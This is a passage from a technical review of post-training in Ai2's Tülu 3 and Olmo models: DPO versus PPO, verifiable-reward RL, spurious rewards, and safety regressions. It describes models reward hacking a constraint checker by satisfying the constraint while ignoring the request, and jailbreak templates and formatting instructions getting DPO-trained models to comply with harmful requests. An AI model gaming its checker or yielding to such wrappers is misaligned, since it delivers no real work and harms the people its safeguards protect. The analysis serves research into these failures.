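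In Tülu 3, by contrast, DPO had been developed over a long period, while PPO relied on an untuned reward model. The best PPO result of 2024 had used a 70B reward model. Lambert and colleagues' comparison shows that PPO gave no advantage with the effort they could put into it, but not whether a well-tuned PPO would have beaten DPO.

### When theory favours each method

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with the two-stage route used for PPO, in which a developer trains a reward model and then a policy. It assumes unlimited data and perfect training for both methods. Under those conditions, the outcome depends on whether each model is flexible enough for its task.

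| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal behaviour** | Both reach the ideal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | The two-stage route is at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy model is too limited to represent the ideal policy, the two-stage route finds the policy with the highest reward among those it can represent. DPO finds the one that best predicts the preference labels, which may earn less reward. Shi and colleagues prove that training DPO on fresh responses does not always close this gap. If instead the reward model is limited, its errors carry over to the policy in the two-stage route, but DPO avoids them. When both models are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

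Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO needs more data than a reward model, which only has to judge finished responses. DPO learns its reward through the policy's token probabilities, so at every token it must also account for how good the likely continuations are. What it has to learn can therefore be complicated even when the true reward is simple.

The proof covers a small case with two-token responses. If $d$ features describe a response and only $k$ of them affect its reward, a reward model trained on $n$ preference pairs can reach an error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of which affect the reward, and a million pairs, these errors are roughly 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

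Reaching the lower error requires searching for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. Shi and colleagues also offer an efficient method, but its guaranteed error is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.008 in this example, which is worse than DPO's. DPO's lower bound applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size the efficient method's guarantee is never better than that bound. The proof therefore shows that a reward model can need less data than DPO, but not that it does with ordinary training.

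Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, matched the predictions. The two-stage route beat online DPO when the true reward was available and half of the policy's layers were frozen, but lost to it when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was mostly frozen. When Shi and colleagues cut the number of preference pairs from 9,000 to 1,000, separately trained reward models also performed better than the rewards implied by DPO models.

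Shi and colleagues cite PPO's lead in the 2024 Ai2 study as support for their account. Their account fits the finding that the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback produced the best assistant. It explains less well why the 13B mixture model produced a slightly worse one despite doing better on both RewardBench and the best-of-16 average. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible policy for a given reward model, but real PPO runs stop early and can exploit the reward model's errors. It also assumes that the starting model wrote both responses in every pair. Most Tülu pairs came from other models, and that mismatch is one of the main reasons to expect fresh responses to help.

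### Fresh responses or a different loss?

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) addresses that mismatch. Coverage is the extent to which the training responses include the kind that a good policy would write. As an on-policy model improves, its new responses provide better coverage, which helps the next round of training. In the paper's experiments, on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved steadily, while existing methods sometimes got worse with more rounds. The paper also proves that training can converge in two rounds when it combines on-policy responses with a carefully designed set of offline ones, so constantly generating new responses may be unnecessary.

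Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the effect of freshness most directly, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and changed only how often the model that writes the responses received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. In online DPO, the response-writing model had the latest weights at every step, and in the semi-online versions it fell a few updates behind. They also tried GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO that needs no value model.

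They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them. The table shows the mathematics models' scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the chat models' scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
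| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on mathematics and 23 on AlpacaEval 2, and scored close to GRPO. Both versions of DPO used the same loss, so the gain came from training on fresh responses. Semi-online DPO got most of the benefit and is easier to run efficiently, because the model can generate many responses in parallel between updates. Even a delay of 100 updates did no harm on mathematics, but it made training unstable on chat.

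These results seem to contradict the failed Tülu 3 trial of online DPO, but the mathematics runs used different rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues checked answers with a program, whereas Lambert and colleagues relied on a reward model. This difference matters because the usefulness of fresh responses depends on the quality of the feedback on them. The Tülu 3 trial also started from a model that had already been through DPO, which left less to gain.

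The chat gains came with serious losses in other skills. Online DPO on chat prompts lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. An average across many skills, like Ai2's, would include such losses. Responses also grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the team had to correct for length when choosing checkpoints. Training on both kinds of prompt together avoided the drop in math, and the resulting model scored 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

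*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared more losses under identical conditions. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems, using preference pairs built from each model's own answers. At 1.5B, a version of GRPO scored 58.0 on GSM8K and offline DPO scored 49.1. This again favours online training, although SFT on the reference solutions reached 54.4. The paper has no online result at 7B, so the advantage may not hold for larger models.

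Li also trained 1.5B-parameter models with 20 variants of DPO, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better than standard DPO after correction for multiple comparisons, but five seeds are too few to rule out moderate differences. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher than standard DPO, but the difference was not significant because standard DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

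SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points, yet at 7B it scored highest of the five methods tested, with 85.8 to DPO's 83.9. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the settings may also have contributed. He lists a β of 0.1 for the study and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. If SimPO used that β, its target was for the chosen response's tokens to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's on average. With the values in the Tülu 3 table, the target ratio is below 2.

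The differences between algorithms almost vanished outside the training task. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, the training task, but only 0.5 points on MATH and a similar amount on three general reasoning tests. A large lead on the training task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will produce a better general assistant.

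## What did reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards add?

In the original Tülu 3 models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved performance on the tasks used in training and changed little else. The gains were larger in Tülu 3.1 and Olmo 3, for which Ai2 changed the algorithm and trained on far more responses. Researchers disagree about what such gains mean, because some models get better at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

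### How the checker assigns rewards

RLVR keeps the objective used in preference training and replaces the reward model's score with a program's verdict $v(x,y)$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

A response receives a reward of 10 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. A response that reaches the length limit without finishing receives −10 instead. Lambert and colleagues settled on 10 in pilot runs and did not tune it further.

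| Source of prompts | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | Whether the last number in the response equals the known answer |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | Whether the answer, found by any of several extraction rules, matches the known one |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | Whether the text meets the constraint |
| Total | 29,946 | |

Suppose the GSM8K prompt is the baker problem, whose answer is 18. The training prompt also contains the same eight worked examples that the benchmark uses, to encourage the model to write out its steps. If the response ends "6 + 12 = 18, so the answer is 18", the program extracts 18 and the reward is 10. If it ends "She sells 18 loaves, including 6 in the afternoon", the program extracts 6 and the reward is 0, although the answer is right. A response with faulty reasoning still gets 10 if it ends in 18.

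The team made the constraint prompts by adding constraints of the types in IFEval to instructions from the Tülu 2 mixture. One such prompt might be "Suggest three names for a bakery. Use only lowercase letters." The program checks only for capital letters, so the single word "ok" would earn the same reward of 10 as three good names in lowercase.

Several earlier methods also trained models on answers that a program can check. STaR (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. TRICE (2023) treated the reasoning as a hidden variable and trained the model to make the correct answer likely across many possible lines of reasoning. VinePPO (2024) used PPO with a reward for correct mathematics answers, but estimated values from extra responses started partway through a solution instead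 of using a value model. Lambert and colleagues described RLVR as a simpler form of these methods. They added a second kind of checkable task, following precise instructions, and made RLVR the last stage of a recipe for a general assistant.

### Experiments on one task at a time

Before the final runs, Lambert and colleagues trained an 8B DPO model separately on GSM8K, MATH and the constraint prompts. Each run generated about 100,000 responses, or about 13 passes through the problems in the case of GSM8K. They repeated each experiment with β set to 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. On all three tasks, both the reward on the training prompts and the score on the matching benchmark rose.

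Tülu 3 then used GSM8K to test other parts of the method, including the starting point for PPO's value model. Starting from a general reward model gave a higher GSM8K score and a higher average across all benchmarks than starting from the DPO model, probably because the reward model had already learned to score responses, while the DPO model had only learned to write text.

Adding the reward model's score to the reward from the answer-checking program made the results worse and the average scores noisier. The reward model also scores style and tone, which can only distract from correctness on a problem with one right answer. The final recipe therefore uses only the program's reward.

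The team also compared runs that started from the SFT model with runs that started from the DPO model. Both reached the same training reward, but the runs from the SFT model moved further from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Despite the equal training reward, the runs from the DPO model usually did better on the test questions, which supports keeping DPO in the sequence.

### Overoptimisation with a correct checker

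Replacing the reward model with a program that compares numbers did not eliminate overoptimisation, even though a confident tone cannot affect the program's result. As Lambert and colleagues lowered β, the KL divergence grew and the average score usually fell, even while the training reward stayed high.

The objective gives some idea why. For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximises it multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{10/\beta}$. At β = 0.05 the factor is $e^{200}$, so the ideal policy would almost always answer correctly if the reference model ever does. Reaching that point requires little movement. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$, a policy that produces only its correct responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of

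$$-\log p$$

If a model already solves a problem half the time, training it to solve the problem every time requires a KL divergence of at least 0.69 nats from the starting model. Any further divergence comes from changes that don't increase the reward, such as shifts in wording or length. The checker doesn't penalize these changes, even though they can damage other skills.

The constraint prompts have a more serious weakness, which is that the program checks only the constraint and not the rest of the request. Lambert and colleagues published examples in which an overoptimised model satisfied the constraint but neglected the request itself. The reply "ok" to the bakery prompt would be an extreme case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed verifiers, notes that a model can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces a response that triggers it. In one experiment covered by the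 review, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after the researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A model is much more likely to trigger this flaw by chance than most others, because it only has to ignore part of a request, which may be why the Llama-based Tülu models exploited it.

### Why a clear gain on GSM8K barely moved the average

The final 8B run combined all three kinds of prompt and raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6, or about 44 more correct answers out of 1,319. MATH rose by 1.7 points and IFEval by 1.3, which is only about seven of IFEval's 541 prompts.

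These three gains total 6.3 points, which raises the twelve-benchmark average by 0.53. Scores on the other nine benchmarks fell by about 1.6 points in total, mostly on safety and TruthfulQA, which lowers the average by 0.13 and leaves the published gain of 0.4. An average over twelve benchmarks is a poor measure of a stage that targets three of them. The 3.3-point gain would matter to a developer of a mathematics tutor, but a developer of a general chatbot might reasonably skip the stage.

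### The 70B run hardly learned, and the 405B run stopped early

At 70B the scores barely changed. Lambert and colleagues attributed this to the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁷, a third of the rate at 8B. They give β for this run as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, but neither value would have kept the model from improving in a long enough run. Even at 0.7, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a correct response by about 1.6 million.

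A model can improve a lot while its KL divergence stays below 1. By the formula above, a model could go from solving every problem 60 percent of the time to solving it every time with a divergence of only 0.51. The evidence that the 70B model learned little is its benchmark scores. MATH rose by only 0.7 points from 62.3, despite plenty of room to improve. GSM8K stayed at 93.5, where little room remained.

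For the 405B model, the team trained on the MATH problems alone. After 75 updates, the MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3, by far the largest gain from RLVR on any benchmark in the original Tülu 3 models. Ai2 noted that MATH improved more in this model than in the smaller ones. This is weak evidence that RLVR works better in larger models, because the 405B run also used different prompts and the 70B run used a very low learning rate.

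### From PPO to GRPO in Tülu 3.1

Ai2 released Tülu 3.1 8B on 12 February 2025, according to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*. It starts from the same DPO model as Tülu 3 8B and differs only in the reinforcement learning stage, where Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaced PPO. GRPO takes the advantage from a group of responses to the same prompt instead of from a value model, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. If the rewards in a group are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

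$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers the baker problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. With rewards of 10 and 0, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it. If all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

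The table shows selected scores from Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, the model's documentation page.

| Test | After DPO | Tülu 3 (PPO) | Tülu 3.1 (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| BBH | 65.8 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
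| Average of twelve | 64.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

Eleven of Tülu 3.1's twelve scores are higher than Tülu 3's, and its safety score is lower. The BBH gain may not be real, because Ai2 later corrected its BBH evaluation, which raised Tülu 3's score from 66.0 to 69.0 and its average to 65.1. If Ai2 had already used the corrected version for Tülu 3.1, the two models are level on BBH and the average gain is 1.2 points instead of 1.5. Reinforcement learning therefore added between 1.6 and 1.9 points to the DPO model's average in Tülu 3.1, compared with 0.4 in Tülu 3.

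Without a PPO run of the same length for comparison, the extra training in the GRPO run explains this at least as well as the new algorithm does. Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B* lists 100,000 responses and a β of 0.05 for the PPO run. The GRPO run used a β of 0.01, dropped the −10 penalty for unfinished responses, and had generated 1,474,560 responses by the chosen checkpoint, almost 15 times as many. Ai2 also mentions further tuning of the settings alongside the new algorithm.

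The extra responses came from sampling the same 29,946 prompts repeatedly. Each of the 1,920 steps used 48 prompts with 16 responses to each, for a total of about 92,000 prompts, or roughly three passes through the set. The model had many more attempts at each problem, so it was more likely to find a correct solution to a hard one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives theoretical support for the basic method. It proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated GRPO updates settle at a success probability higher than the reference model's. This still holds approximately if sampling and optimisation errors are small. The proof covers only success on the training reward, so it doesn't guarantee gains on other benchmarks.

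### What changed for the longer runs of Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ai2 built its reinforcement learning stage on GRPO and adopted several fixes from other groups:

- It discards groups in which every response has the same reward, because they contribute nothing to the update.
- It no longer divides by the standard deviation. With the division, a lone correct response among 16 has an advantage of 3.9, while a correct response in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without it, and with rewards of 1 and 0, the figures are 0.94 and 0.5, so very hard and very easy problems no longer dominate to the same extent.
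- It averages the loss over tokens instead of over responses, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response.
- It raises the upper limit of PPO's clipping rule, which gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely.
- It corrects for small differences between the probabilities computed by the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. A cap keeps any single correction from becoming too large.

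Ai2 also widened the set of rewards for Olmo 3. For coding prompts, a program runs the model's code against test cases. For general chat, where no program can decide whether an answer is good, an LLM judge scores the response. That part of the reward is therefore not verifiable in the original sense and can have the same faults as any LLM judge.

The longer run for Olmo 3.1 gives the best evidence on how long this kind of training keeps improving a model. The 32B Think model's average score rose by 1.7 points in the first 750 steps and by 2.9 in the next 1,550. The gain per 100 steps fell only slightly, from 0.23 points to 0.19.

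The same run also lost the gain from DPO on AlpacaEval 2, possibly because it had no KL penalty. Without one, the policy could drift further from the style it learned during DPO over the run's more than 2,000 steps.

### When random rewards work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported a result that made many RLVR gains look suspicious. Nathan Lambert is an author of both this paper and *Tülu 3*. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, for 300 steps with GRPO and changed only the reward rule. The table lists the MATH-500 gain for each rule, along with the gains Lambert gave in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

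| What earned a reward | Gain in *Spurious Rewards* | Gain in *Interconnects* |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 | 21.4 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 21.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 | 19.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though random rewards contain no information about mathematics. This main finding holds in both sets of figures, but they differ by up to 6 points and rank random rewards and rewards for boxed answers in opposite orders, so the order of the lower rows is unreliable.

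Shao and colleagues found that other models behaved very differently. OLMo 2 7B and its SFT version improved substantially only with correct answers and stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards. Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. These are the closest comparisons to Tülu, because Tülu 3 8B starts from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they tested, and Ai2 made the OLMo 2 SFT model with a version of the Tülu 3 recipe. Models already trained with reinforcement learning improved very little with nearly any reward.

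On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the advantage of rewarding correct answers also became clear on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data was collected. Spurious and weak rewards changed that score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Three explanations that are still competing

Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code to work through mathematics problems, though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 percent when they did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

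They attribute the strengthening of the habit to the clipping rule. Random rewards should push a token's probability up and down equally on average. Clipping upsets this balance because once the probability has risen by 20 percent, further rewards no longer count but punishments still do. A token that starts at a probability of 0.10 reaches this limit at 0.12, and random rewards then tend to push it back down. A token that starts at 0.90 can never reach its limit of 1.08, since a probability cannot exceed 1. This downward pressure therefore affects rare habits but not common ones, and accuracy rises if the common habit happens to be helpful.

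*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. It gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6 percent of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 percent. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall during training with spurious rewards. However, its tests treat questions the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion.

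Memorisation cannot easily account for gains in other models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, but not on the others tested. Llama almost never reasoned in code on either, before or after training, so a habit of reasoning in code can't explain these gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. (2026) argue that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a model more confident in its usual answers, which is not enough on its own to improve them. They also argue that the outcome depends on how strong the model already is, and that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. Their evidence includes training data that, as far as they could establish, do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but some doubt remains because the other study found contamination in the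 test questions.

A later experiment suggests that the prompt also plays a part. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and put a number on the last line. The instruction alone can still elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The study worked mainly with OLMo 2 but observed the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which weakens the claim that Qwen differs from all other models. Of the replies, it is the most relevant to Tülu because Llama 3.1 8B is Tülu's base model.

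*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping rules. Some reported gains may also be inflated because the starting scores were measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued this after comparing the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from official releases and standardised evaluations. A model that starts with the wrong prompt format can gain many points by learning the right one. Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to wording that an irrelevant prompt could raise its initial score.

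### New skill, answer format or old habit?

Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the Tülu gains. Llama 3.1 8B could complete very few MATH-500 problems, and Lambert and colleagues had removed overlapping examples from the later training data. Spurious rewards also failed in most Llama and OLMo runs, which suggests that correct rewards contributed to the gains. Lambert and colleagues do not report the direct test, which would be to train the Tülu DPO model with random rewards and everything else unchanged.

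Answer format probably explains a small part of the mathematics gains. The evaluation prompts include eight worked examples for GSM8K and four for MATH, so even the DPO model had examples of how to present its answer. The MATH checker also accepts several formats. These precautions address much of the criticism that starting scores were low because of answer formatting. But RLVR trained on GSM8K prompts with the same eight examples and extracted answers the same way, so the model may have become better at this test format.

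Answer format could matter more for the wider gains of Tülu 3.1, such as the 4.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests a skill that no RLVR prompt addressed. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's gain outside its training tasks comes from changes in answer format. Scoring rules can easily create such an effect. For example, if the answer extracted from a response to a multiple-choice question isn't a letter, the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math searches the rest of the response for one. Under a stricter rule without this fallback, a model can gain points just by learning to put the letter in the expected place.

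The 405B run is the clearest case of RLVR bringing back an existing ability. Nearly half of its MATH gain recovered accuracy lost during DPO. The remaining 3.9 points above the SFT score could be new skill or greater reliability. The benchmark score can't show which, because it counts only one attempt per problem.

Greater reliability is the more likely explanation for most of the Tülu gains, because the model can only learn from correct solutions it has already produced. If it solves a problem 25 percent of the time, a group of 16 responses will almost certainly contain a correct one. If it solves the problem 1 percent of the time, the chance is about 15 percent, and if it never does, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Over a long run, solutions that were once rare can become common and make harder ones reachable, which makes greater reliability harder to distinguish from new skill. The 8B PPO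 run, with about three passes through its prompts, left little opportunity for this. The Olmo 3.1 run left much more, so its 7-point gain on AIME 2025 is harder to attribute to format or old habits.

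## How did refusals, jailbreak resistance and unintended behaviour change?

Supervised fine-tuning taught the Tülu 3 models to refuse most of the harmful requests in Ai2's tests. DPO then weakened this behaviour at all three model sizes. At 8B and 70B, most of the loss was on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Researchers traced similar losses in Ai2's later OLMo models to preference pairs that reward the model for complying.

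### What the safety score counts

Lambert and colleagues averaged six tests, each with equal weight. A classifier called WildGuard labels each response as a refusal or as compliance.

| Test | Prompts | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | Refuse |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 prompts that put HarmBench requests inside jailbreak templates | Refuse |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts based on 13 jailbreak methods | Refuse |
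| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items, 45 percent of them adversarial | Refuse |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all with adversarial wording | Refuse the harmful ones, answer the others |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones with similar wording | Refuse the unsafe ones, answer the others |

Only the last two tests include harmless requests, so the average depends much more on refusing harmful requests than on answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100 on the first four tests, 44 on XSTest, and between 50 and 90 on WildJailbreakTest, depending on how heavily that test weights harmless prompts. Its average would be between 82 and 89. The finished Tülu 3 models average between 85.5 and 88.3. The average is therefore a weak check on needless refusals, and the individual test scores are more informative.

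Two of the safety tests, WildJailbreakTest and WildGuardTest, are also closely related to the training data. Their companion training sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, supplied 100,000 of the 110,983 safety prompts used for SFT. Lambert and colleagues removed the examples that overlapped with the safety tests, about 1 percent of each training set. The remaining prompts probably still resemble the test prompts in style, and the unseen suite has no safety test to show how much this matters.

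### Are safety data independent of other skills?

Lambert and colleagues describe their safety data as "orthogonal" to the rest of the SFT mixture, meaning that it affects little besides safety. When they removed it, the 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but every other score changed by less than 2 points, and the average on the unseen suite fell only from 29.9 to 29.7. A developer can therefore add this kind of safety data to an SFT mixture with little risk to other skills.

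Data for other skills, by contrast, can change the safety score. Removing WildChat raised it by 2.1 points, and the preference data later lowered it by more than that. The model also either learned some refusals from the rest of the mixture or retained them from the base model. Without safety data it still scored 74.7, close to the 75.2 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant.

A model trained only on refusals of harmful requests could learn to refuse anything that contains an alarming word. To prevent this, the SFT data include contrastive prompts, which are harmless but resemble requests a model should refuse. One example is a question about how to kill a computer process. Many of these prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not simply comply. Besides unsafe requests, it covers incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, tasks the model cannot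 perform, and questions that treat the model as a person.

Lambert and colleagues report that contrastive prompts helped prevent needless refusals. But their ablation removed all the safety data at once, so it doesn't show how much the contrastive prompts contributed.

### Which tests fell after SFT

The table gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn.

| Test | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 → 94.4 → 94.7 | 98.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 |
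| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 → 69.7 → 62.0 | 93.7 → 69.0 → 67.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 → 87.0 → 85.5 | 95.3 → 87.0 → 86.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 → 98.9 → 98.5 | 99.1 → 99.2 → 98.9 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 → 81.1 → 78.8 | 88.6 → 86.3 → 86.2 |
| XSTest | 90.4 → 92.4 → 93.3 | 91.1 → 94.9 → 92.4 |
| Average | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |

Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger account for 80 percent of the net fall at 8B and 94 percent at 70B. HarmBench and Do-Anything-Now contain the same kinds of harmful request, and differ only in that Do-Anything-Now adds a jailbreak template. The 70B model lost 1 point on HarmBench and 26 on Do-Anything-Now. It could still recognise a harmful request after DPO, but a template was much more likely to get around the refusal.

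The 405B model's safety average was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RLVR. After SFT, it scored 6.7 points below the 70B model, so the larger model was not safer by this measure.

The finished Tülu 3 8B model still averaged about 10 points above Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. At 70B, Tülu 3 also had a higher average than the Llama and Qwen models, but it did worse on Do-Anything-Now, scoring 67.7 compared with 80.0 for Llama and 93.3 for Qwen. Before DPO, it had matched Qwen on this test.

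### Why did jailbreak resistance fall?

One possible cause is that DPO reduced refusals of every kind, which would explain the gain on XSTest. At 8B, XSTest rose by 2.9 points, or about 13 of its 450 prompts. The model had not become stricter on HarmBench, so most of these were probably harmless prompts that it had stopped refusing. But refusing fewer harmless prompts can't explain the fall on Do-Anything-Now, where every prompt is harmful.

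Another possible explanation is dilution, in which a model may lose a behaviour because later training contains too few examples of it. The effects of RLVR, which used no safety prompts, partly fit this explanation. Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B each lost 6.0 points on safety in this stage, but the 405B model gained 1.2 points while training only on mathematics problems. Dilution is less convincing for DPO. Lambert and colleagues list 63,695 safety prompts for that stage, or 15 percent of the listed total, compared with 12 percent for SFT. The exact share in the final mixtures is unclear because the listed total is larger than either mixture.

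A more direct explanation is that GPT-4o rated responses on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. Suppose one response to a jailbreak refuses and another complies. The refusal might get 2 for helpfulness, 1 for instruction-following and 5 each for honesty and truthfulness, an average of 3.25. If the compliant response gets 4 on all four, it becomes the chosen response, and DPO trains the model to comply.

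A 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a 13B reward model on UltraFeedback, whose method Tülu 3 adapted. It scored 52.2 on the safety part of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50, so the model had learned almost nothing from UltraFeedback about when to prefer a refusal. A 13B reward model trained instead on a mixture that included HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 85.9.

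The published scores cannot separate the effect of dilution from that of the judge's criteria. A researcher could test this by removing the published preference pairs in which compliance beat refusal and repeating DPO. If dilution were the only cause, removing them would not help.

### How Chatbot Arena votes lowered safety

The 2024 comparison of preference datasets includes a much larger drop in safety score, which followed training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers to their own question and vote for the better one. Tülu 2 13B scored 91.8 on safety before preference training. DPO on the site's 2023 votes lowered the score to 67.3, and DPO on the 2024 votes lowered it to 58.1. PPO on the 2023 votes lowered it less, to 79.4.

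Dilution is an unlikely cause. DPO left the score at 92.6 with 500,000 pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and at 91.9 with 6,949 pairs of mathematics solutions, though neither dataset has much to do with safety. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. People may also usually vote against a refusal of their request, whatever it was.

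This safety score is not comparable with the one for Tülu 3. It combined XSTest with ToxiGen, which tests for hateful text, and included no jailbreak tests. Training on UltraFeedback left the score almost unchanged at 91.9, but the score could have missed a loss of jailbreak resistance like the one in Tülu 3.

### Tracing a failure in OLMo 2 to its pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes the kind of experiment that can separate the effect of dilution from the effect of the judge's criteria. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used OLMo 2 7B, whose preference data came from a version of the Tülu 3 method with the same judge.

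The failure appeared when a harmful request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The SFT model refused these prompts, while the DPO model often complied. On one of them, the compliance rate, measured over 100 responses, rose from 0 percent with the SFT model to 95 percent with the DPO model. Without the formatting instruction, both models refused the request every time. Goodfire measured the effect on 120 prompts from real conversations and found a stronger effect in OLMo 2 32B.

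To find the responsible pairs, the researchers collected 150 generated prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. They ran each response through the SFT model and averaged its internal activations into a vector $h(y)$. The change in behaviour is then

$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left[h(y_k^{\mathrm{DPO}})-h(y_k^{\mathrm{SFT}})\right]$$

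where $y_k^{\mathrm{DPO}}$ and $y_k^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ are the two models' responses to prompt $k$. For each preference pair $i$, they computed a similar difference between the chosen and rejected responses:

$$d_i=h(y_{c,i})-h(y_{r,i})$$

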